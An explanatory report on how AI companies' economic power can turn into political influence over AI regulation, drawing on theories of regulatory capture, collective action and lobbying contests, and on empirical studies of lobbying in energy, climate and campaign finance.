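# How AI companies' economic power becomes political influence over AI regulation

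## What does it mean for economic power to become influence over AI rules?

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) have a large financial stake in how governments regulate it. A rule may require a company to test a model before release, publish its safety practices, report serious incidents or keep a person in charge of what a system does. Each of these duties is expensive, takes time or limits what the company can do. Companies therefore try to influence the rules, as firms in other regulated industries do. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than half a century about how often such efforts succeed.

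The claim that wealth becomes influence has three parts. Companies pay for political activity with profits, or with money from investors who expect profits. That activity changes what policymakers know, fear or want. As a result, a rule is weaker than it would have been, arrives later, or differs in kind, for instance by placing a duty on the businesses that use a model instead of the company that built it. Any of these steps can fail. A company may spend heavily and persuade nobody, or win over a committee chair whose bill then dies for unrelated reasons. A legislature may also write a weak rule without any company having asked for one.

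### The means of influence

Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a decision, and disclosures in the United States and the European Union (EU) make part of it public. Campaign money affects who holds office and what officeholders expect at the next election. In the United States, much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Companies also fund university research, think tanks and advocacy groups. They hire former officials, and their own staff take government jobs, a pattern known as the revolving door. They also argue their case publicly in advertisements, interviews and essays.

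*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen mechanisms of influence, several of them less visible than a donation. A company's delegate can stall a committee that writes technical standards. A legislator can adopt an executive's views only because the executive has high status, without receiving anything. A company can also influence which problems and options policymakers consider (agenda-setting), or gain influence by controlling or flooding the information that regulators depend on (information capture).

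Structural power is the influence companies have without lobbying, because governments depend on business for investment, jobs, taxes and services. An official may soften a rule for fear that a company will build its next data center elsewhere, even if the company never threatens to. The political economist Susan Strange used the term more broadly, to mean the power to shape the frameworks within which everyone else acts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to AI, where control over computing infrastructure affects which capabilities anyone can develop. Structural power is the hardest of these means to document, because it leaves no record of meetings or payments.

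### When influence counts as capture

Critics of AI policy often describe it as "captured". Wei and colleagues use the word only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

Neither industry influence nor a weak rule is enough on its own to show capture. Suppose a company's engineers show an agency that a proposed safety test does not measure what the agency thinks it measures, and the agency fixes the test. Industry has changed the rule, and the public is better off. Wei and colleagues consider some participation of this sort inevitable and desirable because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold. A weak rule may be bad policy without being the result of capture, since legislators may have misunderstood the technology, run out of time or followed voters who want few restrictions.

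Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the definition, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. They accept that requiring intent will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

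The public interest is hard to define. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected fourteen different goals. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter proposes one workable benchmark, the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That helps when an agency is carrying out an existing law, but it helps much less in AI, where much of the fight is over what the statute should say. Two people can agree on every fact about who met whom and still disagree about whether capture occurred, because they disagree about how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

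Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this in simple algebra. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the minimum net benefit that makes a regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η,

and weak when the regulation still clears the threshold. Take invented figures of 100 for B, 60 for K and zero for η. A capture loss of 15 leaves a damaged rule that is still worth keeping. A loss of 50 leaves a rule that does net harm. The distinction matters for the remedy, since weak capture calls for repair, while strong capture may justify repeal or a fresh start with a new rule and a new agency. Moss and Carpenter suspect that the strong form is rare.

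### Rules that are too weak and rules that keep rivals out

The older theory of capture was about too much regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He reasoned that a cash subsidy attracts new firms that compete away the gain, while a rule that limits entry protects it. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would seek control over entry, and he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

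Later scholars have narrowed the thesis. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and cites that famous line as the main example. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which firms get regulation weakened, delayed or left unenforced. They judge it probably much more common today than the pursuit of entry barriers. One reason is that health, safety and environmental rules impose costs across many industries, so firms can unite more easily around a message of lower costs than around a barrier that helps some of them and hurts others.

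Both versions have supporters in AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, follows Stigler in arguing that well-organized technology companies will shape the laws meant to restrain them, and that the resulting rules will entrench those companies. Dickinson also argues that courts applying general law on fraud, contract and injury would do better than new statutes. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead about rules that are too weak or absent.

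A single law can barely constrain large developers and still burden their smaller rivals. For example, a reporting duty may require nothing that a large developer does not already do, while a small rival has to hire staff to comply. A company's public support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives. It may sincerely care about safety, want to burden competitors, or prefer a mild rule to a strict one.

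### How rules are made, and where companies can step in

A US federal law starts as a bill that a member of Congress introduces. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote; the House and the Senate must then pass identical wording, and the president signs or vetoes it. Companies can offer draft language before a bill exists, testify, propose amendments in committee, press party leaders over what reaches a vote, and appeal to the White House. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) studied the hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. A bill must get through every stage to become law and can be stopped at any of them, so a company that prefers existing law has an easier task than one that wants a new statute.

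Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would override state laws too, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

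State laws follow a similar path, with a governor in the president's place. Many state legislatures sit for only part of the year and employ few staff, so a lobbyist who can supply finished text is more valuable to them. A company that loses in the legislature can still press the governor for a veto. If that fails, it can turn to Washington, because a federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. State AI laws include California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

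Statutes often leave the details to agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Companies can meet officials before the proposal appears, submit comments, and sue afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much comments change the rules. Some studies reviewed in the paper find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, also reviewed there, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

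In the EU, the European Commission proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend it until they agree on one text. The regulation then applies directly in every member state. Companies can approach the Commission officials drafting the regulation, members of Parliament, and their own national governments, which can raise their concerns in the Council. They can seek influence again after adoption, when standards bodies and the Commission, through its guidance, decide what a general duty means in practice.

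The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date, shows how long such a law stays open to influence. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, and Parliament and the Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final text appeared in July 2024, legislators amended it in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028.

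### Telling influence from coincidence

Suppose a government softens a proposed AI rule after a year of lobbying, and the final text matches what the companies wanted. The companies may have caused the change. But as Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, the same match could occur if officials were representing constituents who agreed with the industry, or if the public interest and the industry's interest coincided on that point. Officials may also have changed their minds about the costs.

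Showing that companies had a motive and benefited from a rule is not enough to show that they influenced it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and existing stations stood to gain from the scarcity of frequencies. Historians commonly attributed the decision to the stations' quiet influence. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records and found essentially no evidence for that account. They found no sign that broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

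The easiest way to check whether lobbying caused a rule change is to compare dates. If officials had settled on the change before the companies contacted them, lobbying cannot explain it. If the companies made contact first, that is weaker evidence that lobbying did cause it, because companies also lobby hardest when a change already looks likely.

Comparing successive drafts of a bill with companies' submissions can show that a clause entered the text in a company's own words. Even then, an official may have accepted the clause on its merits, so the reasons officials gave one another at the time matter as much as the wording.

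Comparison cases ask what happened where the industry's interest or effort was different. Stigler did this with the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits, and wanted them most where their freight traveled short distances, since trucks competed best on short hauls. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states he estimated

limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads,

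with the limit in thousands of pounds, farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, the average rail haul in miles, and good roads as a percentage of state highways. An extra 100 miles of average haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, as the theory predicts, and the three factors together accounted for half of the variation among states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter.

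The regression shows that rules tracked interests, but not that railroads did anything to shape them. Stigler mentions in passing a detail that is arguably better evidence. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound payload on trucks that served only one railroad station, but half that on trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with the railroad. Concern for road surfaces cannot explain the difference.

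The clearest way to test whether lobbying changes legislators' decisions would be to lobby a randomly chosen group of them and compare their decisions with those of the others. An advocacy group can do this on a small scale with its own letters and meetings, but nobody can do it with a frontier developer's whole political budget. Carpenter and Moss think that most questions about capture can't be answered by experiment.

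The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act show how hard it is to tell whether companies' economic power has shaped a rule. Parliament approved the amendments in June, and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Their official purpose was to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels only bought itself more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). A delay suits companies that face new duties, but it also suits officials who are not ready to enforce them and governments worried about Europe's competitiveness. To separate these explanations, it would help to know when the Commission first planned the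 delay, whose wording the amendments used, and whether duties that no company had fought were delayed as much as those that companies had fought.

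## Why would large gains lead companies to spend on politics?

A rule that would cost a company a billion dollars gives it a reason to hire lobbyists. The public may lose just as much if the company gets its way, yet most people will do nothing. Economists explain the difference by how many people share a gain or loss and what each of them could do about it.

### Few winners, many losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily work together to advance it. If a group wins a favorable policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, one person's effort also makes no noticeable difference to the result. A self-interested member will therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding, and if everyone does this, the group never acts.

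Suppose that dropping a safety rule would save five companies $100 million each and cost 100 million people $10 each. The public would lose $1 billion, twice what the companies would gain. But hardly anyone will study a bill and travel to a hearing over $10, while any one of the companies could spend $5 million on lobbyists and still gain $95 million if the rule were dropped, even if the other four paid nothing. The dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) adds that small groups can use selective incentives to make their members contribute. The largest members still tend to contribute more than their share, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

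Stigler's theory of regulation had to explain why a democracy would grant favors that cost the public more than they bring the industry. His example was the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well. Stigler thought voters would reject the quota if they were informed about it and could vote on it directly. Instead, they elect representatives who decide on hundreds of matters, and learning about any one of them usually takes more effort than the possible savings justify. A representative who turns down ten large industries makes ten organized opponents and can't count on support from voters who each saved a few dollars.

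Stigler offered only a "plausible conjecture" that concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behavior, and he mentioned Olson only in a footnote. ProMarket (2021) presents his view as firmer, describing him as taking from Olson the conclusion that the more compact group of producers will win.

### How much would each side spend?

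A simple model makes the argument more exact. An industry and its opponents fight over a rule. Winning is worth V₁ to the industry and V₂ to the opponents. They spend x₁ and x₂, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. The industry chooses x₁ to maximize its expected gain,

V₁ × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁,

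and the opponents do the same with their own stake. Each side keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, so that

V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

The two sides therefore spend in proportion to their stakes. The industry spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

| Industry's stake | Opponents' stake | Industry spends | Opponents spend | Industry wins |
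|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 27 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 96% |
| 9 | 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

When the industry's stake triples from 9 to 27, its spending rises by only 15%, because the opponents see worse odds and cut back. The industry never spends more than 1, the value of winning to its opponents, however large its own stake becomes. If the industry's stake stays at 9 and the opponents' stake rises from 1 to 9, the industry spends nearly three times as much and wins far less often. A richer industry therefore won't necessarily spend much more on politics unless it meets organized opposition. A sudden jump in its spending may even be a sign that it has become less sure of winning.

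Olson's point affects how much of its stake a group acts on. If members decide separately, each considers only a personal share of the loss, so the whole group spends as if it had only one member's stake. If a million people each stood to lose nine millionths of a unit, together they would have 9 units at stake, as much as the industry. But they would spend so little that the industry would win almost every time while spending almost nothing.

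The model assumes that a dollar is equally useful to both sides and that defenders of existing law have no advantage. It also leaves out voters and officials with opinions of their own. Given these simplifications, the model is useful as a guide to incentives, but its 90% figure is not a forecast.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972, Tullock asked why political spending was so small compared with the sums that governments control. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder updated his puzzle in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and organizations raised and spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defense contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government awarded about $134 billion in defense contracts. In a more extreme case,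 they use another researcher's estimates to calculate that $192,000 of contributions in 1985 bought the sugar industry more than $5 billion over five years.

Companies gave too little for contributions to have reliably earned returns like that. If such returns were reliable, companies would have given more until the returns fell. Only 60% of Fortune 500 companies had a political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects voluntary donations, mostly from a company's managers, and gives limited sums to candidates. The average PAC contribution was $1,700, when the law allowed $10,000 per candidate in each two-year cycle.

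Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most campaign giving is not an investment. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion contributed, about $115 each, and they gave because they cared about politics or because a friend asked. In races for state governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose in step with personal income, and after accounting for income, the size of the state government's budget made no difference to spending. Candidates who can raise money from millions of small donors do not depend on any one company, so companies give little because their contributions bring them little leverage.

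Other explanations for low political spending leave more room for influence. Contributions may buy companies access, a chance to make their case, and they may do most of their persuading afterwards. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in 1997 and 1998, so counting only contributions leaves out most of their spending. Free-riding also holds spending down, because a company that pays for a gain to its whole industry keeps only part of that gain.

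The contest model suggests a further reason for low spending: an industry with weak opponents does not have to spend much. In that case, small sums can go with a great deal of influence, whereas the leverage argument implies that small sums mean little influence because money has little leverage. Spending totals alone can't settle which explanation is right. That requires studies that measure what companies gained from lobbying.

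The 2000 figures also predate super PACs. PACs spent only $20 million on independent campaigns in the 2000 election. The argument that small donors dilute company money is weaker when a handful of donors can fund a campaign with no spending limit.

### Lobbying as help for legislators who already agree

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start by asking why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them. If lobbyists were trying to buy votes or change minds, they would concentrate on undecided legislators. Advocacy groups with no campaign money to offer also get meetings easily, which is hard to explain if access is for sale.

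Their answer is that legislators lack time and staff. A legislator may want to amend an AI bill but never get to it because the office is working on health care and farm prices. A lobbyist can supply the policy analysis, the wording of an amendment, arguments for a speech and a count of likely votes. In economic terms, this help shifts the legislator's budget line, meaning what the office can do with its limited time and staff, without changing the legislator's preferences.

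Suppose an office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 of them on AI. If a lobbyist saves it 10 hours, say by writing a speech it had already planned, the office effectively has 110. If it keeps its priorities in the same proportions, it will spend 2 of the extra hours on AI and 8 on other things. An office that already spent 80 of its hours on AI would put 8 of the 10 into AI. Hall and Deardorff therefore expect lobbyists to help their strongest allies most. They add that most lobbying works like a matching grant, in which the lobbyist contributes more as the office does more. If the lobbyist offers an hour of work for every hour of staff time, 20 staff hours produce 40 hours' worth of progress. The office may well move staff onto the issue to take advantage of the offer, leaving something lower on its list undone.

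The theory also predicts that lobbyists will favor allies who can get more done with the same help, such as committee chairs, and will rarely approach opponents or uncommitted legislators. Ellis and Groll's *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* extends the theory by modeling policymakers who also act strategically and can induce lobbies to help them.

If this account is right, wealth matters because it pays for experts, and the effect of their work often won't show up in voting records. The legislator would have voted the same way regardless, but without the lobbyist there might have been no amendment to vote on. A well-informed advocacy group could also use this method without rich donors, though it would have fewer people to lend.

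### Influence that needs little or no lobbying

Because governments depend on private investment, officials may soften a rule before any company asks. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a version of this argument famous in the 1970s. This kind of influence, called structural power, avoids the free-rider problem that arises when a company pays to lobby for its whole industry and its rivals share the benefits. A company that builds a data center in a cheaper or less regulated place is only following its own interest, but many companies doing so separately put as much pressure on a government as a coordinated campaign would.

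Structural power is limited, however, because it depends on whether a company could go elsewhere and whether officials believe it would. A company that has already built a data center can't easily move it, so its bargaining position is strongest before construction begins. Officials also hear about the danger to investment mainly from companies, which have reason to exaggerate it, so structural power depends partly on ordinary persuasion.

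A threat of lobbying can have a similar effect. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an agency that proposes a rule and an industry that can then fight to weaken it with analyses, testimony, political pressure or lawsuits. Let zero stand for no regulation, which the industry prefers, and let x be the strength of rule that the agency wants. An amount of fighting e costs the industry αe² and costs the agency βe, since officials dislike having their proposals pushed back. When Congress has left the agency enough discretion, the final rule has strength

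x − β/(2α).

Suppose x = 10 and α = 1. If fighting is no burden to the agency (β = 0), the agency proposes a rule of strength 20, knowing that the industry will push it back by 10, and ends up with the strength of 10 it wanted. If β is 12, the agency proposes 8, the industry pushes it back by 4, and the final rule has a strength of 4. If β is 20, the agency proposes nothing and the industry does not lobby. As the agency's burden grows, the rule gets weaker and the visible lobbying shrinks.

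Groll and O'Halloran suggest that this last case could serve as a definition of agency capture. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires showing that the public was worse off. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a good reason not to treat a quiet rulemaking as a sign that industry had no influence.

### Does market power lead to political power?

The economist Luigi Zingales and others have argued that these advantages can be self-reinforcing. A company with market power earns unusually high profits, and it uses some of its resources to win rules that protect those profits by keeping competitors out. In a model by Callander and colleagues, the policymaker ends up managing competition to protect the established firm, which harms both competition and innovation.

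Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested the first half of this loop by asking whether companies lobby more after they merge. Their theory predicts that they will, because a merged firm keeps more of the gain from a favorable rule. When two rivals win such a rule, competition between them passes part of the gain on to customers, so neither has much reason to spend money lobbying for it. In the paper's two-firm model, with a market-size parameter of 2 and a weight of 1 on the regulator's own view of good policy, total lobbying rises from 0.32 to 0.50 after a merger. A 2021 draft of the paper relied more directly on Olson, treating lobbying as a public good that established firms underprovide until a merger solves their coordination problem.

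The data cover federal lobbying and PAC contributions by about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded, for each half-year from 1999 to 2017. If two firms that each spent $100,000 on lobbying merge and then spend $200,000, their total lobbying has not increased. To avoid counting such cases as increases, the researchers treated firms that would eventually merge as one unit from the start and added up their spending.

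They first compared each unit's spending before and after a merger with that of other firms, adjusting for revenue and, in the fuller version, for industry trends and election cycles. But something else, such as foreign competition, might push firms both to merge and to lobby. Their second method therefore used merger waves. When mergers surge in an industry, a firm that began with much of its revenue there becomes more likely to merge, for reasons that may have little to do with its own politics.

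Across the two methods, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year after the average merger, about 15% to 35% of what merging firms typically spent. PAC contributions rose by roughly $4,000 to $10,000, but that result was not statistically significant in every version. Firms also became more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team. The effects were stronger for large firms and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts, and trade associations also spent more. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that firms were lobbying to get the merger approved, since spending barely rose in the six months before it. Companies also did not talk to investors more about political risk after merging, which counts against the idea that they were defending themselves from new hostility.

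This is fairly good evidence that concentration raises lobbying, although the researchers call it "far from conclusive". They note that McCarty and Shahshahani, who compared whole industries, found no strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying. The merger study also doesn't show what the extra lobbying was for or whether it succeeded, so it doesn't test the second half of the loop. A frontier developer that becomes dominant by attracting investment and customers, rather than through mergers, may behave the same way, but the study can't confirm this.

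Large companies can also gain from a rule they did nothing to obtain, so such gains alone do not show that the loop is operating. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established firms can bear the cost of US drug-approval requirements more easily than small innovators, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank bank-safety reforms led many smaller banks to close.

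### What can break the loop

Companies in the same industry often want different policies. A market leader may seek a rule that a challenger opposes, and the two then spend against each other. In the third row of the table, each side spends 2.25 and wins only half the time, so rivalry raises spending and lowers what either company can expect to gain from it. For this reason, Cowgill and colleagues acknowledged in a 2022 draft that market concentration might increase or reduce lobbying, since two companies that lobby against each other would stop if they merged. AI companies that sell access to their models could similarly lobby against companies that release theirs for anyone to download.

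Politics also gives small companies more weight than the market does. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. So even when an industry gets the regulation it wants, its largest companies may not get the terms they would have chosen.

Free-riding can weaken companies as well as the public. Suppose nine equal firms share the industry's stake of 9, decide separately how much to spend, and face a single opponent with a stake of 1. Together the nine would spend 0.25 and win half the time. If they merged, they would spend 0.81 and win 90% of the time. Real industries partly overcome this problem through trade associations, but most companies stay out of politics altogether. In the merger study, 84% of the units never lobbied the federal government in the years for which data were available.

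Other businesses can organize against an industry more easily than the public can. Stigler found a small example in the licensing of veterinarians. Their customers are mostly livestock farmers, a well-defined group with a reason to resist higher fees, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population introduced licensing later. Businesses that buy AI services could similarly resist when a developer tries to shift a legal duty onto them.

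Legislators can also plan for industry pressure. In the model from *Delegation and Lobbying*, Congress does best by choosing a regulator somewhat tougher than itself. For example, if Congress wants a rule with a final strength of 8 and expects the industry to weaken every rule by 2, it should choose an agency that wants 10.

Voters are the last obstacle to companies' political influence, if they notice it. Stigler's account assumes that voters stay uninformed because learning about an issue takes more effort than it is worth to them. He expected the political system to reflect their wishes better when information became easier to get. An accident, a news investigation or a candidate who campaigns on the subject can quickly inform them. Legislators then have strong reasons to listen, since Ansolabehere and colleagues found that legislators' votes depend almost entirely on their own beliefs,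 their party and their constituents. But voters' attention is hard to sustain, and an agency may write the detailed rules a year or two later, when few people are still following the issue.

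## What does evidence from other industries show about lobbying?

Companies tend to lobby hardest when a change already looks likely, so researchers measuring lobbying's influence have to estimate what would have happened without it. Their estimates of how much lobbying shifts a proposal's chance of passing the US Congress range from an average of 0.05 percentage points to 13 points for a single bill.

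### Energy policy: small effects and high returns

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) examined 538 energy policies proposed in the 110th Congress (2007 and 2008). Kang followed individual policies instead of whole bills because lawmakers often move a provision from one bill to another. For example, an extension of a solar tax credit first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law in the 2008 bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies.

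Kang grouped the largest energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Of the policies that all four lobbied on, 22.9% became law, compared with 0.6% of the rest. This gap is weak evidence that lobbying has great influence, because both sides probably lobby more when a proposal has a real chance of passing. Policies passed more often when supporters and opponents both lobbied (13.8%) than when only supporters did (8.4%), and opposition is unlikely to help a policy pass.

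To deal with this, Kang used a more elaborate version of the contest model. Each policy starts with a chance π of becoming law, and after lobbying the chance is

(π + F)/(1 + F + A),

where F is the combined effort of supporters and A that of opponents. A group's effort is its spending in dollars, raised to the power of 0.29 and multiplied by a small number that Kang estimated separately for each side. Because the power is below 1, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An opponent who spends $1,000 against a policy that was certain to pass cuts its chances by 0.12 points. Spending $3 million, which is 3,000 times as much, cuts them by only 1.2 points.

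Disclosure reports give a company's total lobbying spending but do not divide it among policies. Kang therefore assumed, as in the contest model, that each side spends until one more dollar would bring in exactly one dollar. She then looked for the parameter values that best fit which policies passed, who lobbied on each one, and how much each coalition spent overall.

Lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of 0.054 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.021 to 0.415). Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137% and 152%, depending on the coalition.

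These two results are compatible because the stakes are so large. A shift of 0.05 percentage points changes the outcome one time in 2,000. On a policy worth $10 billion, that shift is worth $5 million on average, so a company that spends $2 million to get it nets $3 million, a return of 150%. The company would need to run 2,000 such campaigns, at a total cost of $4 billion, to expect to change one outcome. The typical stakes in Kang's study were smaller, at roughly $520 million to $820 million per policy, but so were the budgets. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang estimated that the policies were worth over $400 billion in total to major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying.

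The high return depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When effects are small, a coalition that spends until its last dollar brings in only a dollar gains about 1/0.29, or 3.5, times what it spent. That is a return of about 250%, before subtracting the fixed cost of joining each fight. The model also assumes that coalitions lobby only where they expect a net gain. These assumptions make it very unlikely that the model would show lobbying losing money, so the data mainly determine how much it makes.

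Kang checked the estimated stakes against outside figures. The average for 27 policies that authorized direct federal spending, mostly on renewable energy, was $736 million, close to the model's estimate of $770 million for a policy directly relevant to the renewables coalition. Other results are less secure. In the main version of the model, opponents get far more for their money than supporters, who could raise a hopeless policy's chances by only 0.05 points with $3 million, but this difference may disappear when a different equation links spending to enactment.

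The study's largest gap is that it covers only policies already written into a bill, so it misses any proposal that the industry's presence in Washington kept from being introduced. For this reason, Kang warns that her results do not mean policy would stay much the same if lobbying were banned.

### A larger effect on one climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all lobbying spending in those two years, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

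A company's lobbying report does not reveal whether the company expected to gain or lose from a bill. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, used market prices to infer this for a climate bill. Traders in a prediction market were betting on whether the United States would adopt the policy, so the price of the bet tracked the bill's chances. If a company's shares tended to fall when those chances rose, investors expected the company to lose, and the size of the fall shows how much. For example, if a 10-point rise in the bill's chances makes a company's shares drop 1%, passage would cost the company about 10% of its value.

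Meng and Rode compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying. They found that expected losers lobbied more effectively than expected winners. Using a game-theoretic model, they calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42% (Fernandez, 2019, *First-of-its-kind study quantifies the effects of political lobbying*). They valued the lost chance of preventing climate damage at $60 billion in 2018 dollars.

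An earlier working paper, which Rode summarizes on his research page, put the fall in probability at "up to 12 percentage points" and the loss at $45 billion. The published effect is slightly larger, and it is a central estimate rather than an upper limit. The estimated loss rose much more, by a third. Dividing the loss by the fall in probability gives the bill's implied value to the world, which is $375 billion in the working paper and about $460 billion in the published paper. Most of the increase in the loss therefore comes from a higher value for the bill, and a small part comes from a stronger effect of lobbying. The working paper also estimated that companies earned average returns of more than 400%.

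Even if the 13-point figure is right, lobbying probably did not decide the outcome. The bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying, and lobbying raised that to 58%. Given that the bill failed, the chance that lobbying made the difference is 13/58, or about 22%, assuming lobbying could only hurt the bill. Meng lists other commonly cited causes, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

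Meng and Rode's estimate of 13 points is about 240 times Kang's average. Much of the difference comes from what each study covered. Kang averaged over hundreds of proposals, most of which never left committee, while Meng and Rode studied one bill, the most prominent climate bill in American history and one of the most heavily lobbied. Spending alone doesn't explain the whole gap. If Kang's equation held far beyond the sums in her data, a single opponent spending $700 million against a bill with a 55% chance of passing would lower that chance by about 3 points. Many opponents spending separately would lower it more. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the models, or from something particular to a close fight in the Senate.

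### Do donations buy meetings, or votes?

Researchers have run a real experiment on access to politicians, rather than relying on prices or statistical models as substitutes for one. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email describing the attendees as "local campaign donors". The emails to the other offices described them as "local constituents".

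| Most senior person offered | Offices told of donors | Other offices |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors got meetings with more senior people, but they did not get more meetings overall. About eight offices offered donors a meeting with a member or chief of staff, compared with three in the larger control group. The numbers are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The email did not claim that anyone had given to the politician being contacted, so a lobbyist who has hosted that politician's fundraisers may well get a warmer reception.

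The experiment can't show whether better meetings lead to better results. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the House never voted on it. Some offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue.

Clients pay for access. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed lower for a long time. The departure didn't change what the lobbyist knew about policy and procedure, so the drop measures how much clients had been paying for the connection. Clients may overpay, though, so the connection may have been worth less to them than that. Kang also points out that the benefits of such relationships may go to the lobbyists rather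 than the companies that hire them.

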